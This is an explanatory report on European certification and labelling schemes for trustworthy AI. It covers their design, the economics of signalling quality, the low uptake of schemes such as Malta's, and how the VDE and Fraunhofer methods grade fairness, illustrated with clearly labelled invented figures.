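# Certification of trustworthy and ethical AI in Europe: the schemes, their costs, their low uptake and their overlap with EU law

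## What an AI certificate is and what it is meant to do

An AI certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an AI system, or the organisation or person behind it, meets stated criteria. A label is the mark or rating that buyers and users see, and it may be based on an independent audit or only on the firm's own claims. Since about 2019, public bodies, testing companies, engineering associations and research institutes in Europe have offered certificates and labels as ways to show that an AI system is trustworthy or ethical. These schemes are voluntary, and few firms appear to have applied. The AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, now requires many of the same things of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment.

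Certification is much older than AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) groups AI certificates with the American Energy Star programme for household appliances, the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management and the CE mark that many products must carry in the EU. In each case, outsiders rely on a check they could not easily make themselves.

### The chain behind a certificate

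A firm that sells software for ranking job applications may want a certificate for it. Before anyone can check the software, a scheme owner has to write down the requirements it must meet. A scheme sets out these requirements, the kind of thing it covers and the method of checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, allows many kinds of owner, including a government authority, a trade association or a certification body, and the owner need not run the scheme. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but, according to its *Conformity assessment* web page, does not certify anyone, so a firm with an ISO 9001 certificate got it from another body.

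Next, an assessor examines the evidence. Cihon and colleagues describe assessments ranging from reading the application papers to auditing the system itself. A certifier then decides whether the evidence is good enough and, if it is, issues the certificate. One body often does both jobs, though a scheme can split them.

The buyer now has to trust the certifier, and accreditation gives grounds for that trust. An accreditation body examines the certifier and vouches for its competence, impartiality and consistent operation, in the ISO/IEC wording reproduced in the *Accreditation* entry of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project. Accreditation covers only specific activities, so being accredited to audit information security doesn't show that a certifier can judge a hiring algorithm. A scheme can also operate without an accreditor, in which case the buyer has only the certifier's reputation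 to rely on.

The last step is surveillance, the trade's term for later checks. Without it, a certificate describes the software only as it was when audited. This matters more for AI than for a toaster, because the firm may retrain its software on new data a month after the audit. According to a note in iTeh's *ISO/CASCO* catalogue of standards, any scheme behind a third-party mark includes surveillance.

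### Who checks, and what they check

ISO/IEC sorts checks by who makes them. A firm that checks its own software makes a first-party check, or self-assessment. The check is still first-party if an outside consultant does it but the firm hires and directs the consultant. A customer who audits a supplier makes a second-party check. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the firm and has no interest in using the product.

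In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only third-party statements count as certification. Other writers use the term more loosely. Cihon and colleagues, for example, speak of "self-certification" when applicants certify themselves, which they see as an obvious conflict of interest. They rate it as highly feasible, because it involves hardly anyone else, but poor at guaranteeing that the claim is true. Liability after an accident can partly make up for this weakness, but it comes too late if the first accident is a catastrophe.

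What the certificate is about matters as much as who issued it. It may cover:

- a system, such as one version of the hiring software in one use;
- an organisation, such as the firm that builds it and the way that firm manages its data and risks;
- a person, such as an engineer who has passed a course.

These kinds of certificate are easily confused in advertising, but they support quite different conclusions. A well-run organisation can still ship a biased product. Certificates for people are the weakest evidence about any product, and Cihon and colleagues also doubt that they stay useful for long, because methods for testing fairness or explaining a model's output change quickly. They give the example of Elements of AI, a free Finnish civics course that more than 500,000 people had signed up for by 2021. Passing requires completing 90% of the exercises and scoring at least 50% on those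 attempted. The certificate was only meant to show that someone took an introductory course, and these requirements are a fair test of that.

A 2021 survey of the field found no AI certificates for management processes. ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, has since filled that gap. Such standards specify how an organisation must run its processes, but do not test individual products.

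### Why a careful firm might want one

Certificates are meant to inform buyers about qualities of an AI system that they cannot easily observe themselves. An employer can tell within a week whether hiring software is fast and easy to use, but can find out whether it treats older applicants fairly only by tracking thousands of decisions. Economists call a quality like this a credence attribute. Other qualities, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the software before release, cannot be seen from outside the firm at all. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes". They think certification suits both kinds because a certifier can collect data across many cases and look inside the firm.

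*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, which Americans call "lemons". Both therefore sell at the same price. The owner of a good car can't get what it is worth and keeps it, so the cars left on the market are mostly lemons. More generally, when buyers judge by the average, the benefit of one seller's good quality is spread across all sellers, and that seller gets little of it.

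The following example uses invented figures and the simple two-quality model from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the Nobel economics prize that Akerlof shared. In the example, half the hiring tools on offer come from careful firms and half from careless ones.

| | Careful tool | Careless tool |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a buyer | €100,000 | €40,000 |
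| Lowest price the seller can accept | €80,000 | €20,000 |

If buyers could tell careful tools from careless ones, both kinds would sell, and buyer and seller would share a gain of €20,000 on each sale. Because buyers can't tell, they offer at most the average value, €70,000, which is less than the careful firms need. Those firms leave the market, even though their tools would have been worth making. Buyers then work out that only careless tools remain, and the price falls to €40,000 or below.

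Akerlof also described a worse case, in which quality varies smoothly and buyers value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average half that price to their owners, and so three quarters of it to buyers. So nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that this describes AI well. A firm that pays for safety teams and outside testing uses much the same marketing language as one that doesn't, so buyers discount both firms' claims and the careful firm earns no premium. The paper argues that publishing more information doesn't necessarily help, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that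 risk. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

This evidence is suggestive at most. The paper, issued by the Digital Trust Council, makes a case for certification, and its survey covered investors rather than customers. The survey supports the claim that outsiders can't judge quality, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay more if they could judge it.

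For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen professionals who work with AI inside companies in Ireland and the UK, recruited through the researchers' own networks. Ten of them raised the problem of having to take a third party's compliance on "blind faith". The sample is too small to generalise from, but the complaint is what we would expect from Akerlof's argument.

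### The conditions a certificate needs

Suppose the example also includes a certificate, buyers believe that certified tools are careful and uncertified ones careless, and competition among buyers raises prices to €100,000 for certified tools and €40,000 for uncertified ones. A careful firm will want the certificate if getting it costs less than €20,000, its margin at the higher price. A careless firm can charge €60,000 more with a certificate, so it will go without one only if getting it would cost the firm more than that.

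A certificate can distinguish careful firms from careless ones only because of this difference in cost. Michael Spence argued that employers can learn something about ability from a diploma, even if the student learned nothing useful, so long as less able people find it sufficiently harder to get. A €15,000 badge that anyone can buy doesn't meet this condition. Careless firms buy it too, so the average certified tool is again worth €70,000, and careful firms are no better off than before but have paid the fee.

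In practice the difference has to come from the audit. Suppose the audit costs €10,000, careful firms always pass, and a careless firm that fails loses only the fee. A careless firm then gains on average by applying if its chance of passing is above one in six, because a one-in-six chance of the €60,000 gain from a certificate is worth €10,000. To keep such firms away, the auditors would have to catch at least five careless applicants in six. If failures become public and buyers then refuse the tool altogether, a careless applicant also risks the €20,000 it would have earned without applying, so the auditors need to catch only five in eight.

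This logic underlies several of the design rules that Cihon and colleagues draw from research on older certificates. Assessors should be independent, gather their own evidence and return repeatedly, and failing should have serious consequences for the firm. But the assessment must not be so burdensome that firms which would pass decline to apply. In the example, any cost above €20,000 deters the careful firms. These aims conflict because a thorough audit tends to be expensive.

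Akerlof noted that a certifier must be credible to be useful. Credibility is a concern when the applicant pays for the certification. Two of the fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off.

Even with a strict audit, a certificate works only if buyers value careful AI and treat the certificate as evidence of it. If a careful hiring tool cost €80,000 to supply but was worth only €70,000 to an employer, no certificate could make it profitable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a second stable outcome in Spence's model, in which employers don't expect education to signal anything, pay everyone the same, and so give nobody a reason to acquire it. A new AI certification scheme starts in roughly this position and can stay there. If buyers ignore certificates, careful firms don't pay for them, and buyers never see the certified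 products that might have changed their minds.

Not every market needs certificates. If nine in ten tools came from careful firms, the average tool would be worth €94,000, and a careful firm would earn €14,000 without certificates but only €10,000 after paying for a €10,000 audit. Certificates also compete with other remedies. Akerlof's list includes guarantees and brand names, which let disappointed customers punish the seller by going elsewhere. A well-known software company may already have most of the benefits of a certificate.

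A scheme can also fail by properly enforcing criteria that don't serve their purpose, which Cihon and colleagues call "means-ends decoupling." The arithmetic leaves this out because it assumes that the criteria pick out the better tools. Such decoupling is a real problem for AI, since somebody has to decide what "trustworthy" means before anyone can audit it.

### The 2019 guidelines and ALTAI

The usual European definition of trustworthy AI comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in June 2018. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements for it.

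The guidelines came with a trial list of questions, which firms and others tested between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The group published the revised version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020. The table gives the seven requirements, each with a shortened question from the list.

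| Requirement | A question from ALTAI |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Have the people who oversee the system had training in how to do it? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Did you test the system by attacking it? |
| Privacy and data governance | Did you assess the impact on data protection? |
| Transparency | Can you trace which data led to a given decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Did you ask the affected communities what fairness should mean here? |
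| Societal and environmental well-being | Could the system cause workers to lose skills? |
| Accountability | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

ALTAI is a self-assessment. The group recommends that organisations first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, then have a mixed team fill in ALTAI, including developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. Organisations may leave out questions or add their own to suit their sector. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

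Most of the questions are about whether a firm has done something, and few are about how well it worked. On fairness, firms are asked whether they have a definition and a way to measure it, but the list sets no particular measure or acceptable result. A firm whose hiring tool favours men could truthfully answer yes to both questions. This is reasonable in a tool meant to make a team think but a poor basis for a verdict, so anyone who wants to certify against the seven requirements has to supply the missing thresholds.

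ALTAI also gave firms nothing to show a customer. *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, pointed out within days that the list was voluntary and that no scheme yet let companies signal that they followed it. A careful firm in the example above could fill in all seven parts honestly and still sell at the same price as a careless one. The European certification schemes were meant to provide that signal, and most of them took their criteria from the guidelines and ALTAI.

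## The European schemes, who runs them and how many firms took part

Many of the European schemes for certifying trustworthy AI never offered certificates, so their lack of certified firms is not evidence of low demand. Among the schemes that did open, Malta's is the best documented, and it had no applicants nearly a year after its launch. There is less evidence on the others, and two of the best known are not mainly about AI. Denmark's marks companies for IT security and responsible data use, and Switzerland's covers digital services in general.

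### Eleven shortlisted schemes, three in operation

Adra-e is an EU-funded project on AI, data and robotics, and one of its tasks was to promote a label for trustworthy AI. Its *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023) starts from a worldwide list of 39 initiatives. Fifteen of these are codes of conduct or ethics, which generally involve no audit. The report shortlists eleven initiatives, each of which had to be a label or certificate, apply across sectors, and be "developed and in use".

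The project then recorded how far each of the eleven had got, and most of them turn out not to meet the third condition.

| Stage, late 2023 | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Operational | Open Ethics Label; Swiss Digital Trust Label; IEEE's ethics certification (ECPAIS) |
| In progress | Fraunhofer's certification system; EU certification for "Trusted AI" products; Responsible AI Institute certification |
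| Only proposed | VDE's AI Trust Label; Germany's mandatory labelling scheme; Z-Inspection; Malta's national certification; UK Certificate of Fairness |

Some of these were never schemes a firm could join. The German "mandatory labelling scheme" was a recommendation by the country's Data Ethics Commission to legally require operators of riskier algorithmic systems to disclose that they use them. The British Certificate of Fairness had no criteria because its proposers left each industry to define its own. The "EU certification" was a self-assessment against a list of questions for trustworthy AI, with a pilot phase in 2019. This description matches the history of ALTAI, which gave firms no certificate.

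Only four of the eleven shortlisted schemes relied on third-party assessment, according to Adra-e. Another four relied on self-assessment, two allowed either, and the project found no information on who does the assessing for the Swiss label. Only the Responsible AI Institute, which operates worldwide, set a fixed schedule for reassessment, once a year. VDE's label called for "regular" reassessment, and the other nine required it only when needed. Adra-e concluded that the labels had no clear audit structure.

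The table slightly understates how far some schemes had progressed. Malta's scheme was past the proposal stage, since Cihon and colleagues had already described it as open to applicants in 2021. A consortium had also turned VDE's label into a written standard by 2022. The shortlist left out Denmark's D-seal, which was on the longer list. These corrections add only a few schemes to the three in operation, and no known customers.

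The main schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme and owner | Start | What it covers | Who assesses | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI certification, Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Rules 2019, launch 2020 | One AI system in one use | The authority, then an accredited auditor | No applicants by May 2021; inactive by July 2025 |
| D-seal, founded by Danish business and consumer groups | 2021 | A company | The organisation that runs the seal | On offer in April 2026 |
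| Digital Trust Label, Swiss Digital Initiative | Operating by 2022 | A digital service | Not recorded by Adra-e | Operational in late 2023 |
| AI Trust Label, VDE | Proposed 2020, standard 2021–22 | An AI product | The firm itself or a third party | Standard written; no use cases in the OECD's catalogue |
| AI certification, Fraunhofer | 2020 | An AI application | Accredited inspectors | In progress in late 2023 |
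| ECPAIS, now CertifAIEd, IEEE | 2018, criteria 2020 | An AI system | The firm itself or a third party | Operational in late 2023 |
| TRUSTED AI, TÜV AUSTRIA and partners | On offer by 2026 | An AI system in a defined use | TÜV AUSTRIA | "Numerous projects" by September 2026 |

### Malta: a national certificate without applicants

Malta set up its Digital Innovation Authority in 2018, at first mainly to certify blockchain systems. The authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (3 October 2019) extended this to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence In Malta* (2025), an overview by the Maltese law firm Ganado Advocates, the authority called the result "the world's first national AI certification programme". Ganado Advocates dates the launch to 2019, while Cihon and colleagues date it to summer 2020, so the guidelines probably came out some months before the scheme opened.

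Each certificate was to cover one AI system in one particular use. The applicant had to describe how it developed and maintained the system, how the company governed itself and how the system dealt with failures. It also had to name a responsible administrator and show that the system followed Malta's ethical AI framework. In most cases the system needed two extra pieces of software:

- a "harness", which safeguards how the system behaves when specified things go wrong;
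- a "forensic node", which logs the system's activity and has to be physically located in Malta.

The firm also had to tell users in its terms of service how the system complied with parts of the ethical framework. The authority reviewed the application, and an accredited auditor then confirmed the result.

A public body owned the scheme, an outside auditor checked the work, and each certificate covered a specific system rather than a company's intentions. Cihon and colleagues thought that a dedicated regulator made the scheme practical and reduced the risk of inaccurate certificates. The scheme's backers expected demand from government buyers, businesses and consumers, but nobody had applied by May 2021.

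A zero after less than a year, particularly during a pandemic, is weak evidence by itself, but the authority's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) also suggests that it had not been certifying AI systems. In the report, managers describe a decision to widen certification "beyond certification for DLT solutions" (DLT, or distributed ledger technology, includes blockchain). The report's highlights of the year include research grants, scholarships, AI pilot projects and a cybersecurity questionnaire for online shops, but no AI certificate.

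The authority's certification of AI made no progress, even though its spending on AI rose from about €90,000 in 2021 to €3.1 million in 2022. That spending included capital projects, grants and scholarships.

By July 2025, the scheme's entry in an international policy database, OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), listed it as "Inactive – initiative complete". The entry also places the scheme under university degree programmes, so its wording is only moderately reliable. But the status is consistent with the authority's own *Recognitions* page, which lists the approvals currently on offer and omits the 2019 AI certificate. The authority still registers the systems auditors and technical administrators that such a certificate would need.

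### What replaced it

The successor, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, is a general framework for software. It has four levels, and AI is one of the four technologies it can focus on, alongside cloud computing, connected devices and distributed ledgers.

| Level | What happens | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-assessment | Acknowledgment |
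| 1 | Guided development and testing in a "sandbox" | Mark of Credit |
| 2 | Technology review | Mark of Credit |
| 3 | Technology assurance | Certification |

Only Level 3 leads to a certificate. Anyone counting Maltese AI certificates in future will have to leave out the other levels, as well as the certificates for software that isn't AI.

The authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 lists only ten active sandbox applications, for emerging technologies of all kinds. Three participants completed their agreed milestones and left during the year, and one applicant withdrew. The authority also received nine applications from people who wanted to become or remain recognised technical experts, a role that includes guiding sandbox participants.

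The Malta Digital Innovation Authority formally recognised one AI project, the environment and energy ministry's Smart Utilities AI pilot. In April 2026 it gave the ministry a certificate-like document, the *Mark of Credit* (2026), at Level 1 and valid until the end of the year. The mark covers data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures and alignment with the ethical AI framework. The authority judged that any problems it found were minor. It also stated that the mark is not a licence or regulatory approval. The ministry must display a link to the mark on its website.

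This is probably the closest thing to a Maltese AI certificate on record, but it is weak evidence of demand because the recipient is a government ministry rather than a firm competing for customers. The project also appears to be one of six AI pilots that the authority announced in 2022, with about €4 million in funding. If so, the authority was vouching for a project it had helped to set up.

### Germany: two designs for a label

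Germany has produced some of the most detailed thinking on AI labels. The AI Trust Label from VDE, the German association for electrical and information technologies, rates products from A to G, a format shoppers know from European energy labels on fridges. Unlike those labels, it rates qualities such as transparency and fairness separately.

*AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, says that a consortium wrote the standard behind the label in 2021 and 2022. Its members included Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV Süd, as well as university institutes and civil-society experts. They meant their standard to feed into the AI Act's harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give firms a presumption of compliance. Firms can use the consortium's standard for self-declaration or third-party certification.

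The VDE label had industry backing at the design stage, so a lack of early support doesn't explain its failure. But a written standard is only the first step towards certification. The OECD catalogue lists no use cases for the label. This doesn't show that no firm has used it, because the catalogue relies on users to submit their experiences, and most presumably never do.

The project by Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied-research organisation, set out to create a full certification system with a quality mark. It drew on computing, philosophy and law, and was aimed at uses such as finance, health care, recruitment and procurement. Neutral, accredited inspectors would check the products, which would have made the system stricter than a label based on a firm's own claims and easier for buyers to use when comparing products. Adra-e dates the system to 2020 and still listed it as "in progress"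 in 2023. At least for that period, a lack of certificates would reflect an unfinished scheme rather than firms' reluctance.

### Denmark and Switzerland: labels that include AI

The D-seal is a label for companies. Four organisations founded it: the Confederation of Danish Industry, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, SMEdenmark (which represents smaller firms) and the Danish Consumer Council. It was still under development in May 2021. By November, *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse* (Jensen, 2021) was presenting it to a business audience as Denmark's new labelling scheme for IT security and responsible data use.

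The seal's eight main criteria focus on IT security, personal data, AI and data ethics. Every holder gets the same seal, but a company's risk profile determines how many criteria it must meet. Jensen also stresses that the seal certifies companies rather than particular products or services. So a D-seal on a software firm's website doesn't mean anyone has certified its hiring tool, and a shop that uses no AI could presumably earn the seal for keeping its customers' data safe.

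Cihon and colleagues saw a possible problem with the founders' plan for running the seal. A single organisation would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits, and it would be funded by the fees. It would therefore have a financial reason to make the seal easy to get, with no separate body to stop it.

The seal still appears to be in use. *What is the D-mark?* (2026), an April 2026 blog post by the Danish security company SecureFirst, described it as Denmark's official scheme and recommended it to businesses. The post's main list of requirements covers security, data protection, responsible data use and staff awareness, and does not mention AI separately, which suggests that companies buy the seal mostly for cybersecurity. Because the post is a vendor's marketing, it is better evidence that the seal still exists than of how many firms hold it.

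The Swiss Digital Trust Label has a similar scope. Its owner, the Swiss Digital Initiative, describes it as a plain-language label for digital services that covers security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Adra-e lists the fair use of AI-based algorithms as one requirement under fair user interaction, alongside fair interfaces and non-discriminatory access. An online service with little or no AI could therefore carry the label.

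In 2022 the research institute RAND Europe used the label as an example of an operational scheme in a study of 36 self-regulatory initiatives, many of them much less advanced. But its total number of holders, like the D-seal's, would only be an upper limit on the number with certified AI, and the true number is probably much lower. To get a useful figure, you would have to check which holders had an AI system assessed.

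### IEEE and TÜV AUSTRIA: certificates for AI systems

Two of the schemes cover AI systems themselves. The first is run by IEEE, the international engineering association, which began its Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in 2018. The programme, now called CertifAIEd, first focused on transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. In an early project during the pandemic, it made recommendations to developers of contact-tracing apps.

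IEEE had written standards for decades, but as far as Cihon and colleagues knew, it had never run a certification scheme for whole systems. When they reviewed its programme in 2021, it was still unfinished. Developers were to follow a checklist and receive a quality mark from another organisation, and IEEE had yet to decide whether an auditor would verify the applications. Two and a half years later, Adra-e classed the programme as operational, with a seal at different levels and assessment by either the developer or a third party. Many schemes from the same period never opened, but the programme's operational status doesn't show how many developers applied. The scheme is global, so a count would also need to separate European applicants from the rest.

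TRUSTED AI is the Austrian scheme. The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz developed it over several years and market it through their joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. The assessment covers a system's performance in a defined use, its robustness, secure software development and data protection. A firm can start with an initial review, then have its current practice compared with the requirements, undergo a technical inspection and finally receive a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA.

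In *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release on the Austrian service APA-OTS, TRUSTIFAI's managing director Michael Weberberger argues that firms needn't wait for the official European standards because independent certification is already available. The company says it has applied the method in "numerous projects" but gives no number, and a project could mean anything from an initial review to a certificate. A company advertising a certificate has good reason to publish an impressive total, so the vague wording is a mild sign that the total is modest, although consultancies often keep client numbers private.

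TRUSTIFAI offers to help firms prepare for certification, and one of its owners, TÜV AUSTRIA, then decides whether they pass. TÜV AUSTRIA may keep the two jobs well separated, but a customer relying on the certificate would want to know how.

### France and Spain

France has several schemes. LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, certifies the processes by which firms develop AI rather than the finished systems. Labelia and Positive AI also offer labels, and GEEIS-AI is a label on gender equality. Adra-e included GEEIS-AI in its longer list but not among the eleven. Spain planned a national AI seal.

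We can't infer from the Maltese and German schemes how many firms took part in the French and Spanish ones. A testing laboratory with existing industrial clients might well attract more firms than a new regulator on a small island. The claim of low uptake should therefore not be based on France or Spain, and a high French total would be a good reason to revise it.

### How well the numbers support the claim

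The firmest figure comes from a 2021 review by Cihon and colleagues, which examined seven programmes and proposals worldwide. None of the five that dealt with AI systems or organisations had certified an applicant. Malta's had received no applications, IEEE's and Denmark's were unfinished, and the European Commission's and Australia's were only proposals. The review was not exhaustive, but the researchers searched widely and interviewed people at some of the organisations. AI certification in Europe was probably still close to zero two years after the 2019 guidelines.

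Participation after that is less certain. Adra-e found that three of eleven schemes were operational in 2023, which shows that firms had few schemes to choose from but not how many took part.

There is good evidence of low uptake for Malta's scheme. Uptake was zero in its first year, and the later annual reports and the scheme's disappearance are consistent with that. Low uptake is also likely for the two German designs, mainly because neither seems to have reached the market by late 2023, and it is a reasonable guess for IEEE and TÜV AUSTRIA. For the D-seal and the Swiss label, uptake has to be measured by how many firms had AI checked, because a firm can join without any such check.

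Even a good public register can overstate uptake. Certificates expire, as Malta's Mark of Credit does within a year, so a running total of all certificates issued will be larger than the number in force. One company may also hold several certificates for different systems. A better measure is the number of firms that currently hold a certificate based on an outside assessment of their AI. If CertifAIEd, TRUSTED AI and the French schemes together had several hundred such firms, it would be wrong to say that few firms in Europe are certified, though that would still be true of Malta.

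## How an assessor turns a principle into a verdict

To judge whether hiring software is fair, an assessor has to decide what to examine, how to measure it and what result is good enough. Two published German methods go about this differently. VDE's specification splits a principle into graded questions and averages the answers. Fraunhofer's catalogue has the assessor work out what could go wrong, set targets and judge whether the firm has met them. Neither method fixes a measure of fairness or an acceptable result, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same software.

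### How VDE builds a grade

VDE's specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. "VCIO" stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels that connect a principle to the evidence.

| Level | What it is | Example |
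|---|---|---|
| Value | A general concern | Fairness |
| Criterion | A condition for meeting the value | Fairness during development |
| Indicator | A question the assessor can answer | Does the firm have metrics to track fairness? |
| Observable | A possible answer, with its grade | It has one metric: E |

The grades run from A, which scores 0, to G, which scores 6. The assessor grades every indicator, averages the scores within each criterion and rounds the result. The assessor then averages the criteria with equal weight and rounds again to get one letter for the value.

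The assessor can skip some indicators if they don't apply. A few others, called anchors, can override the average. For example, if the firm justifies its claim that its dataset contains no personal data, the whole criterion on protecting personal data gets an A. With a negative anchor, a G on that one indicator gives the whole criterion a G.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that nobody can simply deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and that each step needs new value judgements. For example, they divide fairness into three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and environmental sustainability. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, the 2020 proposal behind the method made environmental sustainability a separate value. Moving it under fairness greatly affects the grade.

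### A CV-screening tool, graded for fairness

Suppose a firm applies for a fairness grade for software that shortlists job applicants. The findings below are invented, but the questions and grades follow the specification.

| Fairness during development | Invented finding | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People considered | Recruiters and applicants, but not wider social effects | B | 1 |
| Target groups | Defined, with reasons | B | 1 |
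| Marginalised groups | Risks documented, but the groups had no part in development | B | 1 |
| Definition of fairness | Used during development only | D | 3 |
| Fairness metrics | One | E | 4 |
| Bias in the data | Analysed, with a published datasheet | B | 1 |
| Trade-offs with other goals | Not examined | G | 6 |

The scores add up to 17. Divided by seven, that is 2.43, which rounds to 2, a C. The specification tells assessors to round "to the next integer", which could also mean always rounding up, and the tool would then get a D. Rounding to the nearest whole number seems the more natural reading, and the rest of the example uses it.

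In the supply chain section, the assessor skips the question about outside labellers because the firm labelled its training data in-house. The firm gets an A for monitoring its suppliers as the law requires. It gets three Bs on the environment, for running its data centres on 99% renewable power, publishing an energy report after launch and recycling its own electronics. The three criteria therefore score 2, 0 and 1, an average of 1, so the tool gets a B for fairness.

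Clean electricity and well-run suppliers have raised the grade from C to B. In the extreme case, a firm could get a G on all seven development questions and an A on everything else. Its average would be 2, and its label would show a C for fairness. This seems a serious flaw in a label meant to help buyers compare products, since an employer who reads "fairness" on a hiring tool's label is probably thinking of discrimination.

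### Choosing the metric and the threshold

So far, the calculation has used no facts about whom the tool rejects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and experienced recruiters separately judge who is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 320 | 160 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 40 | 20 |
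| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 36% | 18% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% |

The specification lists several typical fairness metrics. One is statistical parity, which compares how often the tool shortlists members of each group. The tool does badly on this metric because it is twice as likely to shortlist a man as a woman. Another is equality of opportunity, which makes the same comparison among qualified applicants only, and the tool is perfectly fair by that metric.

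The firm can't easily satisfy both metrics. To bring women up to 36%, it would have to shortlist another 180 of them, but only 40 of the women not yet shortlisted are qualified. Equality of opportunity, however, relies on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified. If the recruiters have undervalued women's experience, the tool can match their judgements perfectly and still discriminate. The choice between the metrics therefore depends on how far the assessor trusts those judgements.

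The firm gets an E for adopting one of the two metrics, whichever it picks. If it adopts both, it gets at least a D, even though one of them shows a gap of 18 percentage points.

An assessor who has chosen a metric still has to decide whether a gap of two points, or ten, is acceptable. The specification gives exact cut-offs for renewable electricity, at 99%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, but none for unequal treatment of applicants. Hauschke and Hildebrandt say that their standard describes products without setting minimum requirements, which buyers and governments can add. But an employer who requires at least a B still won't know how large the product's gap is.

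### How the Fraunhofer catalogue reaches a verdict

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, set out Fraunhofer's method in more than 160 pages, first published in German in 2021. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. The assessor describes the application, its intended use, its life cycle and the boundary between the AI and the surrounding software.
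2. For each of the six areas, the assessor judges how much harm a failure could do. Areas with little at stake need no detailed examination.
3. For the remaining areas, the assessor analyses specific risks and sets objectives, preferably measurable ones.
4. The firm documents what it has done about each risk. The measures fall into four groups: the data, the AI component, its embedding in other software and work processes, and its operation.
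5. The assessor judges whether the measures achieve the objectives and records what risk remains.
6. The assessor weighs the areas against each other and reaches an overall verdict.

For the CV-screening tool, the assessor would probably rate fairness as needing close attention, because a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a job. The objective might be a gap of no more than five points between qualified men and qualified women. The firm could rebalance its training data, adjust the model, have recruiters review a sample of rejections and check the gap every month. If the gap stayed at two points, the assessor would have a reasonable argument for passing the tool.

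This is a better way to reach a verdict than VDE's average. A good electricity supplier can't make up for a missed fairness target, so the tool can fail because of what it does to applicants. But the five points came from the people applying the method. With statistical parity as the objective, the same tool would miss the target by 13 points, so a buyer needs to see the target as well as the certificate.

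Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarising two German studies, report that practitioners regard the catalogue as a de facto standard but find it too long, and that they often want clearly defined performance thresholds. Brajovic, Renner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* that the catalogue's layout makes a developer who wants to check every measure concerning data look through all six areas.

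### Two trials on an art installation

Fraunhofer IAIS's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* says that many pilot projects have tested the catalogue successfully. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), three researchers in Graz who had no product to sell, report a more informative test in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*. They tried to certify part of RIOT, an interactive film installation. A webcam watches the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly.

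The researchers picked RIOT because its emotion-recognition software, EmoPy, is open source and fairly well documented. EmoPy's developers no longer worked on it, although the lead developer answered some questions. The researchers gathered code, articles and videos, treated them all as documentation and filled the gaps with assumptions, including one about which model the installation used.

The assessors rated four of the six areas as medium risk and two, transparency and safety and security, as low. To keep the work manageable, they examined only fairness and reliability. They found reliability certifiable if the testing and documentation improved. Fairness failed because the documents contained no clear metrics or target groups and too little analysis of bias. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025), a shorter workshop paper, adds that they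 didn't calculate any fairness metric because nobody had defined what fairness meant for this system.

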